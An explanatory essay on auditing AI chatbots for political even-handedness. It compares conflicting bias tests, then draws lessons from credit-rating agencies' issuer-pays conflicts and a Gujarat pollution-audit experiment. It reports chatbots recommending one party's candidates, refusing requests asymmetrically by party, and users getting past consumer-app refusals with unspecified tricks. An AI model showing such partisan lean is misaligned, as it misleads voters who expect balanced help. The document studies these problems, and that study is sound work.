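| Convovo, October 2026 | Convovo, no outside funder named | One candidate to name in each of 479 races, three times per model | Names matched to a candidate list, with people reading unclear answers | GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats 97% of the time, Grok 4.7 Republicans 92% |

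### Why the results seem to conflict

Claude scored 99% on Anthropic's test, yet the Post classed 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers as exclusively left-leaning. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic compared responses to opposing requests, while the Post checked which side's arguments appeared in answers to single questions. A chatbot that writes equally good essays for both sides on request may still give only the left's case when asked a plain question. Opus 4.8 is also older than the versions that scored 99%.

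The Post's 30-word limit is an obvious possible explanation for one-sided answers, because a chatbot with so little room may drop the second side. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini usually fit both sides into the same space.

The interface probably mattered too. Schaul reached the models through APIs, the connections software developers use. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* explains that the company adds standing instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, its consumer service, while businesses using the API can write their own instead. Anthropic's 2025 comparison has a similar weakness, because the company ran Claude, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their standing instructions but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably affect even-handedness, so GPT-5's 89% may not describe what ChatGPT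 users saw.

Grok's results look even more contradictory. Americans who rated chatbots' answers in 2025 placed xAI's models among the most left-leaning, and the Post found that Grok 4.3 gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. But Bruinsma and colleagues tested the same version and found it to the right of the other five models on several issues. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, for example, Grok scored +1.22 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), while the others averaged −0.03.

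Much of this conflict comes from confusing a model's position relative to the centre with its position relative to its rivals. The Post also found that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model it tested, which agrees with the Swedish results, with Convovo's, and with Forum AI's finding that only Grok's neutrality failures leaned right. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Grok was to the right of its main competitors in 2026. Whether it was right of centre is much less certain, because that depends on where the tester puts the centre. The 2025 ratings don't show Grok consistently to the right of its rivals, but they concern older versions.

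OpenAI's results are harder to explain. In the Swedish test, GPT was the most balanced of the six models. Neutral or ambivalent texts made up at least half of its output on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with nine for Grok. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in four answers out of five. Both tests used APIs and models from 2026, but they differed in language, subject matter and length, and neither result shows which difference was responsible. An auditor could check whether length was responsible by lifting the Post's word limit, or imposing it on the Swedish tasks, and changing nothing else.

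Two results contradict each other outright only if they involve the same model version, interface, request and standard of fairness. Very few of these results meet that condition. The clearest contradiction is within Anthropic's own test, where two judge models gave different verdicts on the same answers from Llama 4.

### The forced vote and OpenAI's reply

Convovo's researchers asked GPT and Grok whom to vote for and told them to name one candidate without hedging. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

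OpenAI replied that the prompt explicitly demanded a recommendation and that the API "doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". The researchers had reported that the consumer apps for both models refused to answer.

This is a good reply for most voters. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. The reply also doesn't help a business that builds a voter guide on the API, since its customers would get whatever the API produces. Parikh says he later used simple tricks to get the consumer apps to make recommendations, and that their choices largely matched the earlier ones. If so, ChatGPT's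 refusal hides the lean without removing it, though few voters would try such tricks.

The headline percentages also leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the counts from Convovo's public data. Each model answered 1,437 times. GPT chose a Democrat 1,082 times and refused 313 times, and Grok chose a Republican 952 times and refused 375 times. As shares of all answers, GPT's 97% becomes 75% and Grok's 92% becomes 66%. The higher figures show how often each model favors one party when it picks between the two, while the lower figures show how often a user who asked this way would get a recommendation for that party.

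Web search mattered more than the choice of denominator. In a rerun with search turned off and the candidates' names and parties supplied, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. In a smaller sample of 30 races without search, GPT still chose 24 Democrats, while Grok refused 27 times and chose a Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is built into the model and that Grok's comes from what it looks up. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers. The larger rerun can't settle this, because it also changed the information in the prompt. Still, OpenAI's 2025 test left out web search, so it would have missed any bias from the sources a model looks up.

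### Coverage, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of corporate social responsibility. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the environmental, social and governance ratings that six agencies gave to the same companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two sets of ratings move in perfect step. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's have a correlation above 0.9. Credit agencies agree that they are trying to predict whether a borrower will repay, and defaults eventually expose their mistakes. Neither raters of corporate responsibility nor auditors of contested values have a comparable outcome to check their judgments against.

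The three economists sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into differences of scope, measurement and weight. Scope is what an agency covers. One agency might count a company's lobbying, for example, while another ignores it. Measurement is how an agency assesses something that both cover, as when one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases. Weight is how much each category counts towards the total. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. An agency's overall opinion of a company also seemed to affect the marks it gave that company in individual categories.

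A simpler approach for an auditor with two AI tests is to turn one into the other a step at a time. Suppose a chatbot scores 90 out of 100 for balance on abortion and 80 on guns in test A, for an average of 85. In test B, the same chatbot scores 60 on abortion, 75 on guns and 40 on immigration, weighted 40%, 20% and 40%, for a total of 55.

| Change to test B | Score | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
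| None | 55 | |
| Drop immigration, which A doesn't cover | 65 | Scope: 10 points |
| Weight abortion and guns equally, as A does | 67.5 | Weight: 2.5 points |
| Use A's method of marking each topic | 85 | Measurement: 17.5 points |

The shares can change if the auditor takes the steps in a different order, so the order belongs in the report.

The five political tests share too few model versions to calculate exactly how much of their disagreement comes from each source, but the same split helps to locate their differences. The tests differ in scope because they cover different subjects, such as Swedish tax proposals and American congressional races, and because only some allow web search. Measurement is probably the largest source of disagreement. Testers compared paired responses, classified arguments, placed texts on a five-point scale or counted votes.

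The Swedish study shows how much a result can depend on measurement. Its neutral prompts could still point in one direction, as in a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Under these prompts, none of the six models produced mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that support for a proposal as worded isn't a sign of ideology. To measure ideology, an auditor would need to word every proposal in both directions.

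The comparison with parties has a subtler difficulty. For each model, the researchers averaged the distance between its position b and a party's position p over the 97 proposals on which every party had one:

D = (1/97) Σ |bᵢ − pᵢ|

The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The voter guides scored parties' answers only as −2, −1, +1 or +2. A perfectly balanced chatbot would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers. It would appear closest to whichever party most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over the stronger options. The measure therefore gives only weak support to the press release's headline that five of the six chatbots stay in the middle ground.

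How serious a bias appears depends on how much weight a test gives to each kind of question. OpenAI found moderate bias when it gave its models emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal wording had the strongest effect. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any political bias, but that total includes responses about recipes and computer code. If one response in twenty concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 0.2% of the political ones. The share of conversations that involve politics also changes over time. Political subjects came up in about 5.75% of US Claude.ai conversations during one week before the midterms, and in about 10% on Election Day.

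### Trying to overturn a verdict

An auditor should try to overturn a verdict before publishing it. The auditor should first write down the claim, the pass mark, the model version, the interface and the alternative tests. Otherwise the auditor could keep trying alternatives until one gave a welcome answer. The auditor should also ask each question several times. When The Stochastic Parrot repeated one pair of requests, GPT-6 Luna refused to write an email about a Republican neighbour in seven of ten attempts, but refused the paired request about a Democratic neighbour in one of ten. At those rates, an auditor who made each request once would see no difference about a third of the time.

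The next step is to rerun the audit with questions from another group, preferably one whose politics differ from those of whoever wrote the first set. The scoring rules should stay the same, so that any change comes from the questions. The second set also has to be large enough to keep the margin of error small. The Stochastic Parrot wrote 36 pairs of its own, and judge models from outside Anthropic rated two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them, with margins of error running from 82% to 100%. These results fit Anthropic's 99%, but they would also fit 92%. With 1,350 independent pairs, the margin around a score of 99% would be about half a point either way.

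Swapping scorers takes less work, because the auditor can reuse the same answers. Anthropic tried this in 2025 and found that GPT-5 and its own Claude judge agreed on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The two models' overall even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86. But a correlation across six chatbots is a poor check on the order of the leaders when one chatbot is far behind. If a second judge had exactly reversed the order of Anthropic's top four and left the other two scores alone, the correlation would still have been 0.99.

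Llama 4's 66% for even-handedness, the most damaging score in the comparison, was also the one that depended most on which of the two models judged it. Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer was clearly more persuasive than the other, and that Claude marked these down. In the Swedish study, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored everything, including texts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family, and the researchers had not finished checking a sample of 540 responses against human judgement.

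Auditors should also test the scorer on texts whose political leaning is already known. In the Post's test, Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may not have changed the underlying model very much, but the scorer may also have misclassified Arya's arguments. To check, an auditor should give the scorer essays by well-known conservatives and see whether it recognises them as conservative.

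An auditor can test different weights for the measures with simple arithmetic. On Anthropic's main measure, Grok 4 scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%. On a second measure, how often a model acknowledged opposing views, Opus scored 46% and Grok scored 34%. If the second measure has weight w and the main measure has weight 1 − w, Opus's combined score is 95 − 49w and Grok's is 96 − 62w. They tie when w is 1/13, so Opus overtakes Grok once the second measure counts for more than about 8% of the total. If the auditor publishes this threshold, readers can decide whether they would give the second measure more weight. The auditor can also drop each topic in turn to see whether the result depends on a single one, such as abortion.

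The auditor then publishes the whole range. Suppose the pass mark is 80, and an imaginary chatbot gets these scores:

| | Judge model | Left-leaning panel | Right-leaning panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's own questions | 88 | 86 | 83 |
| Rival group's questions | 84 | 81 | 72 |

An auditor who used only the first cell would report a comfortable pass. The six cells range from 72 to 88, and the one failure, on the rival group's questions when right-leaning readers judge the answers, is the result to investigate. Averaging all six gives 82.3, which would also hide the failure.

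### When a single score would mislead

An auditor should not publish a verdict as a single score if any reasonable alternative on its list would move the result across the pass mark, reverse the direction of the lean or change the ranking. The chatbot in the table should therefore get a range and an explanation instead of a pass or fail. A gap no larger than the variation between repeated runs should count as a tie. Anthropic treated its 2025 scores this way, describing the four models that scored between 94% and 97% as similarly even-handed.

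Auditors should report some disagreements as separate results instead of a range. If ChatGPT refuses to recommend a candidate and the API recommends Democrats, a figure halfway between them would describe neither product. The same applies to different standards of fairness. An auditor could report that Claude treats mirror-image requests almost identically, and report separately how often it gives one side's arguments when asked a question. Readers who see "99% even-handed" may assume that the first result covers the second.

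These rules could make it impossible to criticise anyone, because a developer with a bad result can always pay for another test and call the verdict disputed. A developer with several results can also advertise the most favourable one. A new test should count against an earlier verdict only if it examines the same version and the same claim, and if its author fixed the questions and scoring rules before seeing any answers. A test of the ChatGPT app wouldn't overturn Convovo's finding about the API, however well the app did.

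## Who pays the auditor: the record of credit rating agencies

A developer that dislikes an audit result can commission another audit, and under the auditee-pays model it also chooses the auditor. Credit rating agencies have used this model for about fifty years, and economists have measured its effect on their ratings.

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower, known as the issuer, is usually a company or government that has issued bonds. The three largest agencies are Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. On S&P's scale, ratings run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB down to D, for default. Bonds rated BBB or better count as investment grade, and the rest as speculative or "junk". Pluses and minuses divide most grades further, so A is one step above A−.

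### How issuers came to pay

John Moody published the first ratings of railroad bonds in a 1909 book, which people paid for because they thought his opinions were useful. No law referred to the ratings, and they drew largely on public information. Even so, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody rated a bond lower than its price implied, investors began to demand a higher return on it.

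Regulators later gave investors a second reason to read ratings. In 1936 US authorities barred banks from buying speculative bonds, as defined by the rating manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created an official category of recognised agencies. Other rules came to use ratings to set how much capital banks and insurers must hold and which bonds many funds may buy. An investor who thought the agencies were wrong still had to follow their ratings. Bernstein and colleagues point out that under such rules a rating could move the market even if it contained no information about risk.

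Credit rating agencies charged investors for decades, until Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) repeats one explanation from earlier work, which is that the spread of cheap photocopying let one subscriber copy the ratings for everyone else. Charging issuers solved that problem and made ratings free to read. But while investors want accurate ratings, issuers want high ones because they lower borrowing costs.

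### Picking the best of several honest ratings

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed that published ratings can be too high on average even if every agency is honest. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased forecast, the issuer can see several forecasts and publish the one it likes, and investors don't allow for this selection.

An issuer gains more from shopping around for ratings when the agencies disagree more. Agencies will give a simple bond almost the same rating, so shopping around is hardly worth the trouble, but they may give a complicated security very different ratings. Issuers had been paying the agencies since the 1970s, yet ratings inflation appeared only recently. Skreta and Veldkamp think this is because securities had become more complex.

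The same arithmetic applies to an AI audit. Suppose a chatbot's true score for even-handedness, under some agreed standard, is 70 out of 100. Honest tests are right on average but err by a standard deviation of 5 points, in the familiar bell-shaped pattern. If the developer commissions n independent tests and publishes only the best, the average published score is:

70 + 5cₙ

Here cₙ is the average size of the largest of n random errors, measured in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two tests, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five.

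| Tests commissioned | Average published score | Chance of reaching a pass mark of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 72.8 | 29% |
| 3 | 74.2 | 40% |
| 5 | 75.8 | 58% |

This chatbot should fail, and an honestly run test would fail it about five times in six. But a developer that can afford five tests will, more often than not, get at least one pass it can advertise.

Shopping for an auditor raises the score more when the tests are less reliable. The best of five scores averages 81.6 if the standard deviation is 10, but 72.3 if it is 2. The gain is smaller if the auditors tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of five averages 74.1 instead of 75.8.

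A reader who knew the developer had bought five tests could subtract the 5.8 points, but the developer has no reason to mention the other four. If it had to publish all five, their average would be centred on 70 with a standard deviation of only 2.2. Extra tests would then make the result more precise instead of inflating the published score.

On contested value questions, auditors' results differ because of their methods as well as chance. One auditor may compare responses to mirror-image requests, while another counts one-sided answers. A developer can learn from published results which method favors its chatbot, and could then buy a single test from the auditor most likely to give a good result. A rule requiring developers to disclose every test they commission would not expose this, because there would be no other tests to disclose.

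### Inflating ratings to keep clients

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) drops the assumption that agencies are honest. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad investments can default, with probability p. The agency gets a private signal about whether the investment is good or bad, and the signal is right with probability e. The agency sets a fee, tells the issuer what rating it proposes, and collects the fee only if the issuer publishes the rating. Since no issuer will pay to publish a bad rating, an agency that truthfully reports a bad signal earns nothing.

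An agency that lies risks its future business. Investors can't tell at first whether a rating was honest, but if the investment defaults they find out, and they ignore the agency from then on. Let R be the value of the business it would lose. An agency that has seen a bad signal and reports a good one then expects to lose:

e × p × R

The agency inflates the rating if its fee is larger than the future business it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose its signal is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 10% chance of default, and the agency's future business is worth $10 million. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $800,000, so a fee of $1 million would make inflating the rating profitable.

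The model also includes both sophisticated investors, who understand the agency's incentives and discount its high ratings, and trusting investors, who take ratings at face value. The more trusting investors there are, the more an inflated rating is worth to an issuer. Bolton and colleagues conclude that ratings inflation should be worst in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose inflated ratings. They also expect agencies to be more generous to large and repeat clients.

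Their most surprising result is that, across a broad range of conditions, the market works less well with two agencies than with one. A second rating gives investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating.

The model assumes that after a default, investors can tell for certain whether the agency lied, whereas a real agency can say that it was unlucky. This assumption favors the agencies, and Bolton and colleagues concede that it is somewhat extreme.

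### When only one agency charged issuers

Between 1970 and 1974, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

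S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which cut the interest on a typical bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same two switches and found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ones. Where issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic, the companies were later more profitable. The suggested reason is that paying clients share private information with their agency. This finding seriously challenges the usual reading of the 1970s, and the pattern of fees doesn't settle the matter, since the biggest clients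 may also have shared the most information. The two findings are compatible if payment brought agencies both better information and some pressure to rate generously.

Auditors of contested values would get less of the benefit, since they can question a chatbot without the developer's help.

### Competition among agencies

Politicians and regulators long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying Fitch's growth, which was much faster in some industries than in others. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. They used data from 1995 to 2006 to check whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more in industries where Fitch gained more market share.

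They found that the older agencies' ratings got worse in three ways. The ratings rose, explained less of the difference in bonds' market yields, and predicted default less well. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

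The ratings themselves rose modestly. A typical increase of about 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade for roughly one company in five. Comparing each company only with itself over time reduced this to one in nine and made the result less certain.

Auditor shopping probably wasn't responsible. S&P and Moody's rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't hide a bad rating from either. Becker and Milbourn think competition made the agencies care less about their reputations. An agency protects its reputation to earn money later, and a new rival reduces that future income.

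Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were going to change anyway. Becker and Milbourn checked for this in several ways, such as predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share alone, and their result held. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition, controlled differently for hidden differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. A later study of companies around the world, summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), supports Becker and Milbourn's result, finding that global agencies gave more inflated ratings after they lost market power. The American evidence is disputed, but none of these three studies shows that having more issuer-paid agencies improved ratings.

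Reputation seemed to restrain the agencies for a time. In a 2003 study cited by Becker and Milbourn, Covitz and Harrison examined Moody's and S&P over the period 1997 to 2002 and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. In June 2007, according to a Wall Street analyst, S&P was still claiming that "reputation is more important than revenues".

### The complex securities behind the 2008 crash

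That same month, the ratings of complex securities began to fall sharply. *The Credit Rating Crisis* counts more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone, 500 of them by more than ten steps. Over 11,000 of the downgrades in the crisis affected securities that had been rated AAA.

Many of these were collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools loans or bonds, often mortgage securities, and divides the income into layers called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first, so an agency may rate it AAA even if many of the loans in the pool are risky. The bank arranging the deal wants that tranche to be as large as possible.

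Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used data on 916 CDOs from one of the three big agencies to compare the size of the AAA tranche the agency's own model allowed with the size it approved. In their 2009 draft, they report that the agency approved a larger AAA tranche than its model allowed in 84% of cases, and that on average it rated an extra 12.1% of each CDO as AAA.

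The agency made the largest additions to the AAA share of deals that looked worst under the model. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, that share was 42.6%, but the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing. Griffin and Tang checked several possible good reasons for departing from the model, including the manager's experience and insurance on the deal, and none explained the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

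The agency also missed its own standard for how often AAA securities may default. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the looser standard for AA. After correcting for both problems, Griffin and Tang found that the average AAA tranche had enough protection for only a BBB rating.

It is less clear whether shopping or deliberate generosity did more of the damage. If issuers were hiding bad ratings, CDO tranches with only one rating should have turned out worse than those with two. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found this pattern in downgrades up to January 2008, especially for tranches that S&P alone had rated. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one. It also found that agencies gave ratings further above what their models implied when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient.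 Defaults are better evidence than early downgrades, because an agency decides for itself when to downgrade. The second study suggests that requiring two audits won't help much if each auditor is afraid of being the stricter one.

Defenders of issuer-paid ratings fairly point out that the agencies ranked securities in broadly the right order, even in the crash. *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But a pension fund that may buy only AAA securities also needs them to default as rarely as the rating implies, just as a buyer who relies on an auditor's pass mark needs the product to meet the auditor's standard.

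### A rival paid by investors

Egan-Jones, a small American agency, built its business on charging investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality …?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings responded more closely to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones began its coverage, and S&P's rating changes carried more information. A plausible reason is that investors could now compare S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones. Fitch had a different effect in Becker and Milbourn's study, and the most obvious difference between the two newcomers is that Fitch competed with S&P for fees from the same clients.

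Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, improved the market even though it was not the best rater. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared it with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced consistently stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

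Investors can also want inflated ratings. An insurer may like a risky bond because it pays more interest, and a high rating lets the insurer hold less capital against it. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which fits this explanation. No one has quite solved the photocopying problem either. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. It concludes that investor-paid ratings can be more accurate and still fail to displace issuer-paid ones, partly because other investors benefit from them without paying.

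A rating agency can face financial pressure from its owners as well as from fees. Berkshire Hathaway and another large investor together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P to companies in which those two shareholders had important stakes.

### What reform changed

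The first reform came in 2008, when New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three big agencies to agree that issuers of mortgage securities would pay them for their work regardless of the rating they proposed. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but an issuer can still pay several agencies and publish only the best result. They would therefore also require disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. They add that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into accuracy, so somebody should oversee its methods. Jeon and Lovo warn that if fees can't depend on ratings and investors already trust the incumbent agency, a more accurate newcomer may never become established.

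In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to go further, adopting an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. It would have created a board to assign an agency to each new structured security (CDOs and similar products), so that the issuer could no longer choose. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in December 2012, held a public discussion in 2013 and never set up the board. Issuers therefore kept their choice of agency, which is central to both theories of ratings inflation.

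Since 2010, the SEC has required an issuer that hires an agency to rate a structured security to give the same information to other recognised agencies that ask for it. The SEC hoped that these agencies would publish their own ratings and expose inflated ones. Very few did. Nobody pays them for the work, and an agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year must rate at least a tenth of them.

Unpaid ratings could also have created problems. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) show in *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* that an agency can use unfavourable ratings of companies that haven't hired it to frighten other companies into paying for ratings. The same harshness can also earn the agency a reputation among investors for toughness, and under some conditions this makes the whole rating system stricter.

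The European Union relied on supervision by the European Securities and Markets Authority, which has registered, inspected and fined agencies directly since 2011. A 2013 law required two ratings for structured securities, limited how long one agency could rate certain repackaged securities, and restricted ratings of companies tied to an agency's large shareholders. In 2021 the authority fined Moody's companies €3.7 million for breaking rules on shareholder conflicts. European issuers still choose and pay their agencies. Under the law, an issuer that hires two or more agencies must also consider hiring a small one, which may be a mistake if Becker and Milbourn are right that competition lowers the quality of ratings.

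Dodd-Frank also ordered federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, but US states, which regulate insurance, still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. This has led to the current dispute over private ratings, which an agency gives only to the parties to a deal, so outsiders can't check them. Life insurers have bought large amounts of private credit, meaning loans that don't trade on public markets, and many of these loans have private ratings.

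Smaller agencies, now including Egan-Jones, do much of this work. Egan-Jones charges issuers, and in 2022 it paid a penalty to settle SEC charges that it had broken conflict-of-interest rules. Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which sets common standards for state insurance regulators, reported that private ratings were on average nearly three steps higher than their own assessments. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that insurers' reliance on small agencies could inflate assessments of credit quality. The next month Colm Kelleher, chairman of UBS, compared the practice to the ratings shopping that preceded the 2008 crash.

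Some smaller agencies reply that the loans they rate have performed well. That is relevant, but most of these loans haven't been through a long recession, and Bolton and colleagues would expect inflated ratings to look harmless until one came. The commissioners' association has adopted rules, effective January 2026, that let its staff challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by at least three steps, though an insurer can appeal. The rules provide a second opinion that the issuer doesn't pay for, but only for ratings far from the staff's assessment.

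### How far the comparison holds

Defaults expose bad credit ratings slowly, since agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they fall due, and the prospect of exposure didn't stop agencies from inflating ratings in the 2000s. An auditor of contested values doesn't face even this slow exposure. In Bolton and colleagues' formula, p is the chance that an event exposes a bad rating. With p at 10%, the agency in the earlier example expected to lose $800,000 by lying. If p were 0.1%, it would expect to lose $8,000, which almost any fee would cover. An auditor of contested values may care about its reputation as much as Moody's does, but it has less reason to fear that a lenient verdict will damage that reputation.

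Becker and Milbourn mention research in which competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Quick feedback may help explain this, since analysts make short-term predictions that investors can soon check. The investors who use the forecasts also pay for them, indirectly. An auditor working for developers on contested values has neither quick feedback nor payment from the people who rely on its judgments.

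Some misconduct can be detected without waiting for a default. Griffin and Tang's most damaging finding came from comparing the agency's ratings with its own model and written standards, which they could have done before any CDO failed. An outsider could check an auditor of chatbots in the same way if the auditor sets its method in advance and keeps the original scores. This check can't show whether the method itself was fair, so it won't catch an auditor who chose a lenient method because clients liked it.

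The pressure on an auditor also depends on how many clients it has. An SEC review found that 12 banks arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in its sample, so an agency that offended one of them stood to lose a lot of business. Corporate bonds, by contrast, have thousands of issuers. AI has only a handful of leading developers, so it looks more like the mortgage market, where the ratings failed worst.

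Political audits of AI can also be biased in more directions than credit ratings. Bond issuers want higher ratings, and developers want their own chatbots to pass. But a campaign group or foundation may want a particular chatbot to fail, and would be willing to pay for an audit with that result. Charging readers wouldn't remove the pressure, because partisans might subscribe to whichever auditor confirmed their suspicions, much as some investors may prefer an agency that rates high-yield bonds generously. Anyone judging a political audit therefore has to ask what result the funder wanted, which is usually obvious with a credit rating.

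Auditors of chatbots have a clear advantage over the agencies that rated CDOs, because anyone can question a public chatbot, just as anyone can rate a listed company from its published accounts. The CDO agencies depended on issuers for information about the loans in each pool, so an issuer could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding its data. A chatbot developer can advertise its best result but can't stop others from testing the same system and publishing a worse one. The obstacle is money, as it was for the unhired agencies after 2010. A full audit with human scorers from each political camp is expensive, and nobody needs to pay to read the results once they are public.

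## Taking the choice of auditor away from the company audited

In 2009 four economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, began an experiment in which some factories could no longer choose or pay their own auditors. The experiment is probably still the best evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they check don't choose or pay them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

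Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting factories to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired an audit firm, whose staff had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send the readings to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with strict safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any it caught cheating. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Yet factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

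The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
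- For a random 20% of readings, staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took the gap between the two readings for each pollutant and put it on a common scale:

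(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

They then averaged these gaps across pollutants.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, and 73% of their readings fell in a narrow band just below that limit. Back-checks at the same factories found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was complying. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest firms.

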